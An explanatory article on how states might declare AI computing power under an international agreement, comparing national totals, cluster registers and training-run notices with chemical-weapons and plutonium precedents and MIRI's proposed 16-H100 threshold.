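# National declarations of AI computing power in an international agreement

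## What a national compute declaration would count

In a national compute declaration, a state tells other states how much computing power ("compute") it has for artificial intelligence. The declaration could also list the locations of the country's large computing installations or the large AI models its developers are training. As of December 2026, no treaty requires one. The idea comes mostly from researchers who want states to be able to limit or supervise the most capable AI systems. It draws on arms control, where some treaties have required states to exchange totals of their weapons.

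States that want to hold each other to rules on AI have few things to count besides compute. An AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and even its developers cannot reliably establish many of its properties by inspecting it. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives this as a reason to look at hardware. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, requires compute. Compute is physical, so outsiders can detect it and suppliers can withhold it, which is hard to do with data or algorithms. It is also measurable, and few companies control it. TSMC of Taiwan alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

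### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a processor designed to multiply and add very large tables of numbers, the arithmetic that AI models need most. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known families. Each multiplication or addition of two numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Nvidia's H100 can perform 989 trillion FLOPs per second on 16-bit numbers. Faster chips now exist, but researchers still often convert a mixed stock of chips into "H100-equivalents".

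Data centres are the buildings that supply these chips with electricity, cooling and network connections. A cluster is a set of chips that can work on the same task because they are close together or connected by a fast enough network. A data centre can hold several clusters, and a single cluster can also extend over several buildings.

A training run is a computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. The developer passes an enormous amount of text and other data through the model and adjusts the parameters a little at each step. Frontier models are too large for the memory of one chip, and training takes too many steps for a handful of chips to finish in a useful time, so developers divide the work among thousands. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) define large-scale use of AI compute as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months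 in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US research organisation RAND. By the UN board's figures, the compute used in frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, which works out to about a millionfold increase.

The chips used to train AI models also do inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Nothing about a chip, even one installed in a rack, shows whether it will be used for training or inference.

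### Capacity and computation

Capacity is the rate at which a chip, a cluster or a country could perform operations. It is measured in FLOP/s and describes a stock of hardware at a given date. Computation is the number of operations actually performed over some period, measured in FLOP. The two are easy to confuse because many writers use "FLOPS" for the rate and "FLOPs" for the amount. A declaration that mixed them up would be like a country reporting the power of its generators when asked how much electricity it produced last year.

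One formula joins the two:

FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real workload achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and other chips, and because faults interrupt the work.

If 10,000 H100s train a model for 90 days at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, the run uses about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The chips' combined capacity is 10,000 × 989 × 10¹² = 9.89 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, they perform 3.96 × 10¹⁸ operations per second for 7,776,000 seconds.

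The number of chips matters so much because it determines how long a training run takes. A single H100 at the same utilisation would need 900,000 days for this run, or nearly 2,500 years. A thousand would need about two and a half years, by which time the model would be obsolete. A hundred thousand could finish in nine days at the same utilisation, but that is harder to maintain in a larger cluster because the chips spend more of their time communicating.

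Declared hardware gives a much less exact measure of computation than the formula suggests. The number of chips and their peak speed describe the equipment, but utilisation and running time depend on how it is used, so an outsider has to estimate them. If the 10,000 chips ran at 20% utilisation instead of 40%, they would perform half as much computation in the same 90 days. Over a full year at 40%, they could perform about 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is enough for four runs like the one above or one run four times as large, but the chips could also spend the whole year on inference for paying customers and do no training. The hardware figure does set an upper limit, because even at perfect utilisation these chips could not exceed 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

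The ceiling also depends on numerical precision. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a figure in FLOP/s means little unless the declaring state also gives the bit length. US export controls account for this with a measure called Total Processing Performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length.

### Three things a state could declare

The simplest declaration is a national total, one figure for all the AI computing capacity that a state must report. The UN board lists the number of AI chips in use, their energy consumption and their computational capability among the things that states could verify. A country with 100,000 H100s and no other AI chips would declare 9.89 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or 100,000 H100-equivalents. Other states could compare this total with their own figure and, after a second declaration, see how fast it is growing. They could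 not tell from the total whether the chips form one cluster able to train a frontier model or a thousand unconnected clusters of a hundred chips each.

A cluster register would list every cluster above a set size, with the location and chips of each. Other governments could use it to work out which sites are large enough for a frontier training run and how long such a run would take there. Inspectors and satellite analysts would also know where to look. The entries might not add up to the national total, because the register would omit clusters below the threshold, and a state that wanted to hide hardware would have a reason to build just under it. A register would also require a state to disclose more than a national total would. The UN board warns of a "transparency-security tradeoff", which it considers most acute where basic facts such as location or compute capacity could leak other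 strategically sensitive information.

Run notices cover training runs rather than equipment. A state would report each run above a set number of FLOP, ideally before it starts. The UN board describes a version in which developers notify their host government or an international body in advance, and the companies that supply the compute check for that notice before granting access. Governments would then know where frontier models are being trained and by whom, which they can't learn from a total or a register. But inspectors can't count a finished run the following year as they could a cluster, so checking a notice means examining records or measuring the chips during the run.

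Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must establish that what a state declares about its uses of large-scale compute is true, and that there are no undeclared uses. The second task requires accounting for everything that known data centres do and making sure that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Run notices supply the claims about use, and a register lists the known data centres. A national total helps mainly with hidden hardware, because other states can compare it with what they know of chip production and sales.

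One of the checks that the RAND paper proposes again involves both stock and flow. Sensors such as power meters would estimate how much computation a data centre performed, and inspectors would see whether the declared workloads add up to that amount. A shortfall would suggest undeclared work. The method is not ready because it requires an estimate of the best utilisation that a given workload can reach on a given cluster, which Baker and colleagues list among the open research problems.

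### Owning chips and using them

A national count has to assign each chip to a country, and for much of the world's AI hardware the right country is unclear. Suppose a company headquartered in state A owns 20,000 chips in a data centre in state B and rents them over the internet to a developer in state C. The chips count towards A's total if states declare what their companies own, B's if they declare what is on their territory, and C's if they declare what their developers use. If each government chose its own rule, the same chips could be counted three times or not at all.

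This kind of renting is already an issue between governments. The UN board says developers can rent data-centre capacity in other jurisdictions to get around checks that depend on a chip's location. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such a restriction makes sense only if access to a chip can matter as much as possession of it.

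Territory is probably the most practical basis for a total or a register, since the host state can give inspectors access and the owner's government often cannot. It is a poor basis for run notices, because a notice that named only the host state would omit the most relevant party, whoever decides what to train.

Even within a single country, a count of the chips owned does not show how they are used. A government could truthfully report every chip it has without disclosing whether those chips run a chatbot, train a model for military planning or sit idle for lack of electricity. This hardly matters for an agreement that caps hardware, but it matters a great deal for one that forbids some kinds of training. Most of the rules that Baker and colleagues have in mind are of the second kind, since they concern models, data and code.

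### What declarations are for

Governments cannot agree to freeze their computing capacity, cut it by a fifth or keep it within some ratio of a rival's unless they know how much capacity each has when the agreement starts. Agreements that restrict what particular sites may do also need a list of those sites. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, has drafted an agreement on superintelligence that would require states to place their larger clusters in declared facilities.

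Declarations might be useful even without a limit on computing power. A government that does not know its rival's capacity may assume the worst and build accordingly. The UN board argues that a shared, trusted source of information about AI capacities could lower the risk of escalation. Baker and colleagues write that states may refuse to restrain their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, because acting alone could put them at a strategic disadvantage. An unverified figure from a distrusted rival would do little to solve either problem, and might even make matters worse if the recipients took it for a deliberate understatement.

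A declaration is valuable largely because it can be shown to be false. If a state declares twelve clusters above a certain size and inspectors find a thirteenth, that is a breach in itself, and nobody has to prove what the thirteenth was for. Inspectors can compare a list with what they find instead of having to determine whether the country is doing anything forbidden. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could also define a failure to cooperate with inspectors as a procedural violation, even where the inspectors cannot show a substantive one.

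The UN board insists that self-reporting by AI developers does not replace outside oversight, and this applies at least as strongly to states. Still, it expects verification to begin with simple methods, including self-reporting and cryptographic audit trails, because sophisticated checks inside chips would take years to develop and install in enough of the world's hardware. On this view, declarations would come first and better tests would be added later.

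### US-China talks in late 2026

The declarations of the United States and China would matter most, and the two states began regular talks on AI in the autumn of 2026. They held the first dialogue in the United States as part of their trade negotiations, during an eighth round of economic consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). President Xi Jinping's state visit followed from 23 to 25 September. The official Chinese list of its results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents.

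An incident channel loosely resembles a run notice, in that one government tells another about something happening in its AI sector. It is hard to say how close the resemblance is, because, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what kinds of notification each side would give. "Super intelligence" in the title is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

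Xi and President Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) stressed the leaders' differences and reported Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. A day later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's report does not mention this.

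Neither of Xinhua's accounts mentions declaring chips, clusters or training runs, and the talks have produced no published requirement to declare them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could turn broad goals for governing AI into concrete claims that each could check. A group of Chinese and Western researchers published it five days after the Shenzhen meeting. They say that the mechanisms they discuss vary in maturity and that workable arrangements will need more research and testing, involving public authorities and industry. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and AsiaOne listed tariffs as the unfinished business for that meeting.

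## The case for declaring only a national total

If the United States and China wanted to start with as little as possible, each could tell the other once a year the total AI computing capacity on its territory as of 31 December. The declaration would name no companies or sites, and neither government would have to admit inspectors.

A national total would take little effort to compile. A few large companies own most AI chips and know how many they have, so a government could collect their figures and add them up. China already publishes totals for its computing power. To exchange even one number, the two sides would have to agree on which chips count and whose they are. Any more detailed declaration would raise the same questions, and they are easier to settle when only one figure depends on the answers.

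A national total also reveals little sensitive information. A sum over hundreds of sites would not help a rival plan espionage, sabotage or an air strike the way a list of clusters with their addresses would. Companies could keep their own holdings private, at least in countries with several large owners. If a country has only one big cluster, the total reveals that cluster's size.

Because declaring a total requires no access to facilities, governments could agree to exchange totals before they trust each other. Each would compare the other's figure with its own intelligence estimate. A rough match would give some reassurance, and a large gap would give them something specific to ask about. In later years they could break the total down by region, company or cluster, and a government that had kept the reports its companies filed would already have the numbers to do so.

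### Where totals appear in current proposals

No prominent defender of a national total proposes it as a final design. The most detailed proposals for verifying AI agreements all go further, and most do not start with a national total. Baker and colleagues would have organisations confidentially declare the large clusters they own or use. A government could add up the ownership declarations, but the scheme does not rely on the sum. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) starts with finding the chips, either through self-reports and physical inspections or by monitoring the factories that make them. Verifiers would then set aside the facilities that could not support a large training run and check what the others were doing. A national total would not show them which facilities to set aside.

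Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) come closest to describing a declared national total as a first step. In an appendix to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they describe six stages that begin with modest US-Chinese measures. They call the sequence a "hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

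In the first stage, the two heads of state issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They promise, among other things, not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Both governments begin to track AI chips, other hardware and AI research, and make "limited declarations" of what they find. The appendix does not define that term, so a national total would qualify, but so would a count of imported chips or a summary of research programmes.

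The second stage is much more demanding. Each year the two governments confidentially tell each other the purpose and capabilities of each of their "high-consequence" AI systems, the hardware that runs it, and the locations and capacities of the data centres. They do not share model weights or algorithms. They also notify each other before major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds. Meanwhile, other countries begin to report voluntarily how many data centres and large models they have above agreed thresholds, and can use standard forms modelled on the US-Chinese exchange.

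The two countries negotiate binding limits only in the third stage, when they also test ways to check how chips are used. The agreement takes effect in the fourth stage. From then on, anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents must keep it in a monitored facility. The last two stages cover the research needed to make superintelligence safe, and then its introduction.

The plan makes little use of national totals. The United States and China go directly from declarations with undefined contents to declaring data-centre locations. Scher and colleagues separately list sharing the locations of large data centres with other countries that have sizeable AI capabilities as something governments could do today. National counts of data centres are mainly for states that join later, and even then a count would be more useful with a capacity figure than alone. If a country reported 100,000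 H100-equivalents and only four data centres above the threshold, other governments could infer that some of the four were probably large.

In their paper for the Safe AI Forum, Shih and colleagues start instead with the goal and a checkable claim that would express it. They discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based ways to verify the claim, which they regard as complementary. They also want research on verification tools that both countries can trust.

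A national total easily passes the first part of this test. The statement that a country had four million H100-equivalents at the end of the year is true or false, whereas nobody can check whether it "develops AI responsibly". Whether a total is the right claim depends on the agreement's goal. If the two governments want to stop training runs above a certain size, each could declare an accurate total every year and still break the agreement.

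### Chemicals and plutonium

States already exchange national totals in at least two fields. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but permits the industrial use of many chemicals that could be used to make them. It lists the chemicals of concern in three schedules. Those in Schedules 2 and 3 have legitimate commercial uses, and each member state declares national figures for them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

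OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) describes how states declare national totals for chemicals. For each Schedule 2 chemical, a state reports how much the whole country produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported in the previous calendar year. For Schedule 3 chemicals, it reports only production, imports and exports. It also breaks down the trade figures by partner country. The deadline is 90 days after the end of the year.

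States don't have to declare a chemical if the country's total for the year is below a threshold. The threshold is 1 kg for the most sensitive Schedule 2 chemicals, 100 kg or 1 tonne for the others, and 30 tonnes for Schedule 3. States round quantities to three significant figures, so 12,345 tonnes becomes 12,300. If a state exported 25 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to one country, it writes "<30 tonnes" for that country.

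The national figures contain nothing about individual companies or shipments. Each government decides how to collect the data. The UK government, for example, compiles its totals from firms' reports. The public does not see the figures, because the OPCW releases a state's information only with that state's consent, even when it is unclassified.

This is a good precedent for the format but a poor one for relying on totals alone, because the same convention also has states declare individual plant sites. They declare each site that makes more than a threshold amount of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical, or that processes or consumes more than the threshold amount of a Schedule 2 chemical. The totals were also hard to define. Member states agreed the national thresholds for most of these figures only in 2002. They did not agree on what "import" and "export" mean until 2008, and those definitions are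 in voluntary guidelines. Importers' and exporters' figures still often differ. As of the 2022 handbook, member states had no guidelines for national totals of Schedule 3 production.

The plutonium statements come closer to a pure national total. In late 1997 Belgium, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States adopted common guidelines for managing civil plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) circulated them as INFCIRC/549, *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1998). Each government said it would publish an annual statement of its separated plutonium (plutonium already extracted from used reactor fuel).

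The one-page form has separate lines for plutonium in stores at reprocessing plants, plutonium in the course of manufacture, plutonium in finished fuel and similar products, and plutonium "held elsewhere". States round each figure to the nearest 100 kg and report anything under 50 kg only as being below that amount. A second form covers plutonium still inside spent fuel, rounded to the tonne, but China committed only to the first form.

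A completed declaration form gives little information about where the material is. In the IAEA's *Communication Received from the United States of America Concerning its Policies* (2023), the US government declared 49.2 tonnes of separated plutonium for the end of 2022. It listed 4.6 tonnes as fuel or other fabricated products and 44.6 tonnes as "held elsewhere", without naming a site. Most of the 44.6 tonnes is probably in weapon components, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). The statements leave out military plutonium unless the government has declared it surplus. Russia and China leave out even surplus material until they have moved it to peaceful use. A total can also include secret holdings, as when the UK government declared 7.6 tonnes of plutonium outside international safeguards.

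The plutonium declaration form handles ownership well. Its main lines cover all plutonium in the declaring country, and notes underneath give how much of that is foreign-owned and how much the country owns abroad. Japan owned 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2024, of which 8.6 tonnes were in Japan. A compute declaration could use the same arrangement for chips owned by a company in one country but installed in another.

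Governments have not filed the plutonium statements consistently. China's last statement, for the end of 2016, showed 40.9 kg, and it filed none for 2017 through 2024. The United States skipped its report for 2023 and then resumed. Several countries with separated plutonium, including India and Italy, were not taking part when the Institute for Science and International Security reviewed the scheme. Of the roughly 379 tonnes that governments declared for the end of 2024, only about 146 were under IAEA or European safeguards.

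This record weakens the argument that governments can begin with a total and tighten it later. The US statement for 2022 uses the same four lines as the 1998 form. Britain, France and Germany now add figures for highly enriched uranium, which the guidelines do not require, but Japan's own national report has become less detailed. According to Matsukubo's *Reference Material*, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission used to give details for each facility and process, but since late 2022 it has merged the holdings of the country's two main operators.

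The governments that adopted the 1997 guidelines set no timetable for declaring more detail and said only that they were willing to review the guidelines after at least five years. Governments that exchange compute totals could instead put the later stages, with dates, into the first agreement. But they would then have to agree on those stages before the first stage had built the trust it was meant to create.

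### A total kept by the seller

In January 2025 the US government tried to track other countries' AI compute without asking them to declare anything. It could do this because buyers abroad would have needed a US licence or exemption for advanced AI chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) let 18 close allies buy almost freely, blocked nearly all sales to China and other countries under US arms embargoes, and gave each remaining country an allocation.

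The allocation was 790 million units of Total Processing Performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, or 989 trillion operations per second multiplied by 16 bits. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, therefore put the allocation at 49,901 H100-equivalents. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would add up the TPP it licensed to each country from 2025 onwards, and it set up a "Country Allocation Dashboard" on its website. It would normally approve license applications until a country reached its limit and refuse them afterwards. A government that gave the United States suitable assurances could have its allocation raised by up to 100%.

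The rule describes the allocation as a cumulative installed base, but the running total would have been a count of licences. It left out every chip delivered before 2025, as well as small orders, through which a single buyer could import about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. The published method had no step for subtracting chips that broke down or moved abroad. A company with a special authorisation could install up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents in one of these countries by the end of 2027, more than six times the country's allocation.

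A seller's records are also least informative about China, the country whose computing capacity the United States would most want to know. BIS would have licensed almost no exports to China, so its records would have shown almost none of China's capacity, whether from older imports, smuggled chips or domestic production.

The rule did not last long enough for anyone to learn how accurate the totals would be. Most of its requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Shortly before then, BIS announced that it would rescind and replace the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

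Even so, the allocation illustrates a weakness of any national figure, which is that it does not show where the chips are. CSIS, a think tank, understood the allocation as meant to keep the countries concerned at least a generation behind the frontier, which it put at training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. But 49,901 H100s in one cluster, at 40% utilisation, would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 59 days, so a country could stay within its allocation and still have enough chips for such a run. Whether it could carry one out depended on how many of the chips were in one place, and BIS relied on other parts of the rule to control that.

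### How far the ceiling helps

A national total does not show how a state's chips are grouped, connected or used. Supporters of declaring only a total can reply that it still gives an upper limit on how much those chips could compute.

For a small state, the national total may be all that others need, because it limits the size of any run on the state's territory. One H100 working at full speed for a year performs about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP at 16-bit precision. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year would therefore take at least 3,200 H100s, or about 8,000 at a more realistic 40% utilisation. If a state truthfully declares 1,000, others can rule out such a run there without knowing where the chips are. Its developers could still rent chips abroad, but those chips would appear in another country's total.

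The reply is much weaker for the United States and China. A state with ten million H100-equivalents could in theory perform at most about 3.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year, enough for about 3,000 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. Other governments could not tell from the declared total whether it had carried out even one such run.

The ceiling also becomes less useful as the limit on training runs is lowered. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. About 80 H100s at 40% utilisation could reach that in a year, so a national total could rule out a prohibited run only in states with almost no AI hardware.

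If the agreement limits capacity itself, the total is the figure the parties need, but it would have to be more precise than the chemical and plutonium declarations. A total of ten million H100-equivalents, rounded to three significant figures, could be wrong by 50,000. That many chips in a single cluster at 40% utilisation could complete a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

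## The case for a register of every large cluster

A register of clusters gives inspectors specific sites to check. If a state declares only a total of two million H100-equivalents, a government that doubts the figure has no building to visit and no chips to count. A list of 100 clusters whose chips add up to two million would let that government check the claim made about each place, and the total would be only as doubtful as the entries.

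Inspectors could check the register by visiting a sample of sites. Suppose that ten of the 100 entries are false, perhaps because those sites hold more chips than the state has listed. Inspectors who visit 20 sites chosen at random have about a 90% chance of visiting at least one of the ten. But these visits would not find a cluster that the state leaves off the list, and a state that wanted to cheat would probably do that rather than falsify an entry.

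If an agreement only limits capacity, a register gives inspectors most of what they need. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could check a cap on compute ownership by asking for declarations and then making sure that no large clusters are undeclared. Inspectors would not have to find out what the declared clusters were computing.

A state could list every cluster above the register's size threshold and declare the rest of its hardware as a single figure, so that the listed clusters and the remainder add up to the national total. Other governments could not inspect the remainder, but they would know how much hardware the state was asking them to take on trust.

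*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early version of the idea, a directory of who owns each AI chip rather than each cluster. Tracking would start at the factories, of which fewer than two dozen in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. An international consortium would follow the silicon through cutting and packaging, and whoever last held a missing batch would be responsible for it. Once a chip reached its final owner, the directory would link its identification number to that owner, who would report any resale or damage. Inspectors would check the entries by sampling chips at random. Shavit would exempt chips bought by individuals, as long as these remained a small share.

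A directory of this kind shows who owns a chip but not which chips can work together, and that determines how large a model their owner could train in a reasonable time. A cluster register contains this information. Unlike a list of nearly all chips, it needs a minimum size for the clusters it includes.

### What Article V would require

The most detailed draft of a cluster register is Article V of the agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would require each state to keep every "covered chip cluster" in a facility it has declared to the Coalition Technical Body, which would administer the agreement.

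A covered chip cluster is a set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, which together perform 15,824 trillion 16-bit operations per second and have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if someone has networked them to work on the same task. Internet connections outside data centres are slower than 25 gigabits per second, so two neighbours with ordinary broadband would not create a cluster by accident.

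Three standard servers with eight H100s each count as a covered cluster if they are in the same building, even if no cable connects them. Two such servers have 16 chips, just too few to count. A single Nvidia GB200 NVL72, which contains 72 newer chips, is well over the threshold, as is every supercomputer.

The memory limit was added later. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), it is meant to make it harder to spread a forbidden training run over many small unregistered sites. It covers some clusters that the capacity limit would miss. For example, Nvidia's H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so ten H200s are enough to exceed the memory limit.

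States would submit their registers within 120 days of the agreement taking effect and update them regularly. For each cluster, the register would have to list the location, the type and number of chips, any serial numbers or other unique identifiers, and the connections between the chips. The type and number of chips are enough to calculate capacity. The connections indicate whether the chips could train one large model together or only many small ones. Serial numbers would help inspectors notice if a state showed them the same chips at two sites.

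Article V also has rules about the buildings. Inspectors must be able to get into them, which might mean being able to reach every covered cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. A state may not spread its chips over more sites than inspectors can monitor, and it must merge sites if the technical body asks. It should also try to keep AI chips apart from other computers, because mixing them makes it harder to check what the AI chips are doing. Scher and colleagues concede that mixed data centres are common and that separating the hardware may not be worth the trouble.

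Sets of chips below the threshold can stay where they are without monitoring, but their owners may not combine them into a covered cluster, move them between sites to evade monitoring or use them for prohibited training. States may not break up an existing cluster to bring it below the threshold, and they must make "reasonable efforts" to notice when chip sales are creating a new covered cluster. The draft does not require a full directory of every chip and every sale. Once states have catalogued the clusters, Scher and colleagues do not expect many chips outside them to be unaccounted for.

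Before anyone moves AI chips, at home or abroad, the state must give the technical body 14 days' notice and wait for its approval. Inspectors can watch the move. If the chips are going to another country, both governments must coordinate the route and the handover with the technical body. In an emergency, a state can move chips first and report it as soon as practicable. The draft sets no minimum quantity, so read literally, it would make a company wait two weeks to send one spare chip from one data centre to another. A workable treaty would probably exempt routine repairs.

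Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction. Without this rule, a state could report 5,000 chips as scrap and install them elsewhere. Owners may not destroy chips without supervision, and they need permission to salvage or resell the parts.

### Why the line is at 16 chips

The draft agreement would make states report training runs above 10²² FLOP and forbid those above 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a cluster size that makes a forbidden run very slow on unregistered hardware. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 50% utilisation, which they call "realistic but optimistic":

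16 × 1,979 × 10¹² × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

At that speed, a run of 10²² FLOP takes 7.3 days and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes two years. In 16-bit arithmetic, at the same utilisation, the larger run would take four years.

A patient developer could still leave 16 chips running for two years. Better algorithms could also make a model dangerous at less than 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft pairs the cluster limit with a ban on much AI research. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents, which would double the time a forbidden run takes. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body could change the limit immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless approved by the Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China.

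Cost is another reason for setting the threshold at 16 H100s. In 2025, that many cost about $500,000, and very few individuals own them. A hobbyist with a few old games consoles would be far below the threshold. Scher and colleagues also say that smaller clusters are harder to find, and they expect even a threshold of 16 to be difficult to enforce.

One published objection is that a limit of 16 H100s is too low. The largest training runs had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 16 H100s nearly 2,000 years in 16-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation. Even if better algorithms cut the computation needed to a tenth, a limit of about 64 H100s would be enough to keep such a model out of reach for 50 years.

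The arithmetic is right, but it assumes a training limit much higher than 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer with 64 H100s could perform that much computation in six months using 8-bit arithmetic. People who think 10²⁴ is the right limit therefore have good reason to keep the cluster threshold well below 64 H100s, though a threshold of 16 will seem needlessly strict to those who think existing models show that larger runs are safe.

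### A line in the thousands

Baker and colleagues would exempt far more hardware. Their definition of large-scale use starts at thousands of AI chips, and they would count chips in many places as one cluster if a single organisation controls them. They add that it may be practical to set the threshold at hundreds of thousands of chips, because frontier development was already approaching that scale in early 2025.

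Their main worry about a low threshold is consumer hardware. They calculate that 100 high-end gaming graphics cards have the same computing power as 33 H100s. To police clusters of a few dozen AI chips, inspectors would therefore have to make sure nobody was secretly assembling 100 gaming cards.

By the same conversion, about 50 gaming cards have more computing power than 16 H100s. Article V might then apply to an internet café with 50 top-end machines, since the definition of an AI chip can include hardware made for other purposes that would also work well for AI. Scher and colleagues are probably right that their threshold would affect few individuals, but it could affect some small businesses and university departments.

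Inspectors who rely on random samples and approximate measurements may also be unable to tell a small violation from noise, especially if the threshold is a tiny fraction of all the compute they must account for. A high threshold also limits how far governments can intrude on ordinary computing. Baker and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a frontier model might be dangerous even when someone runs it on a small scale.

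The paper gives no exact number because no particular size is especially significant. A slightly smaller cluster can usually do the same work in slightly more time. Leaving the number out is reasonable in a research paper, but a register needs one so that operators know whether they have to report.

The right number depends on the training runs the agreement is meant to prevent. The table below uses the same assumptions as the 16-chip calculation. Large clusters may not reach 50% utilisation, which would make their times longer.

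| H100s in the cluster | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 64 | 6 months | 50 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

If an agreement forbids runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, it can't leave clusters of 1,000 chips off the register, since the owner of one could break the rule in under two weeks. If it covers only runs above 10²⁶, it could probably ignore clusters of that size, as long as their owners did not join them together. Much of the gap between 16 chips and thousands exists because Scher and colleagues want to stop AI from becoming more capable, whereas Baker and colleagues want to supervise activity near the frontier.

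### How much computing power each line would catch

There is a good deal of public data on very large clusters and little on small ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) describes a dataset of 500 single-campus systems that could support large-scale training. Systems with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, but by March 2025 the largest, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000.

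The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues also left out any system with less than 1% of the leading system's performance when it started operating. With Colossus in the lead, the cut-off was about 2,000 H100s. Their data therefore can't show how many new clusters had between 16 and 2,000 chips, the range where the choice between the two lines matters most.

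The research organisation Epoch AI has since studied individual data centres using satellite images, permits and company statements. In November 2025 it covered 13 large American sites, with about 15% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity. By late 2026 it covered 99 data centres, with 15.7 gigawatts of power capacity for computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts their share of the world's deployed AI computing capacity at 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

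The largest data centre in the database is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has just over a million. Together, the five largest sites have about 4.9 million H100-equivalents and 28% of the power capacity of all 99 sites. The other 94 average 120 megawatts each, enough for roughly 95,000 to 150,000 H100-equivalents if they use as much power per H100-equivalent as the five largest sites do.

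These figures do not exactly match register entries. Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them, so one site may contain several clusters. It also calculates H100-equivalents from 8-bit speed, while Article V uses 16-bit speed. Neither difference would change the result for a typical site in the database, which would be on the register whether the threshold were 16 chips or several thousand.

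The other half of the world's AI compute is harder to locate. Some of it must be in large sites that Epoch AI has not found or studied. Epoch AI also warns that many data centres under 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount. But a modern 100-megawatt site can hold around 100,000 H100-equivalents, so many of these smaller data centres would also be far above both lines.

A threshold of 16 chips would probably add many entries but little computing power. If 1% of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by late 2025 were in clusters averaging 50 chips, there would be 3,000 such clusters, 30 times the number of data centres Epoch AI lists. The true share could be several times higher or lower. A government would gain little from those entries if it only wanted to locate most of a rival's capacity, but it would need them to rule out training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

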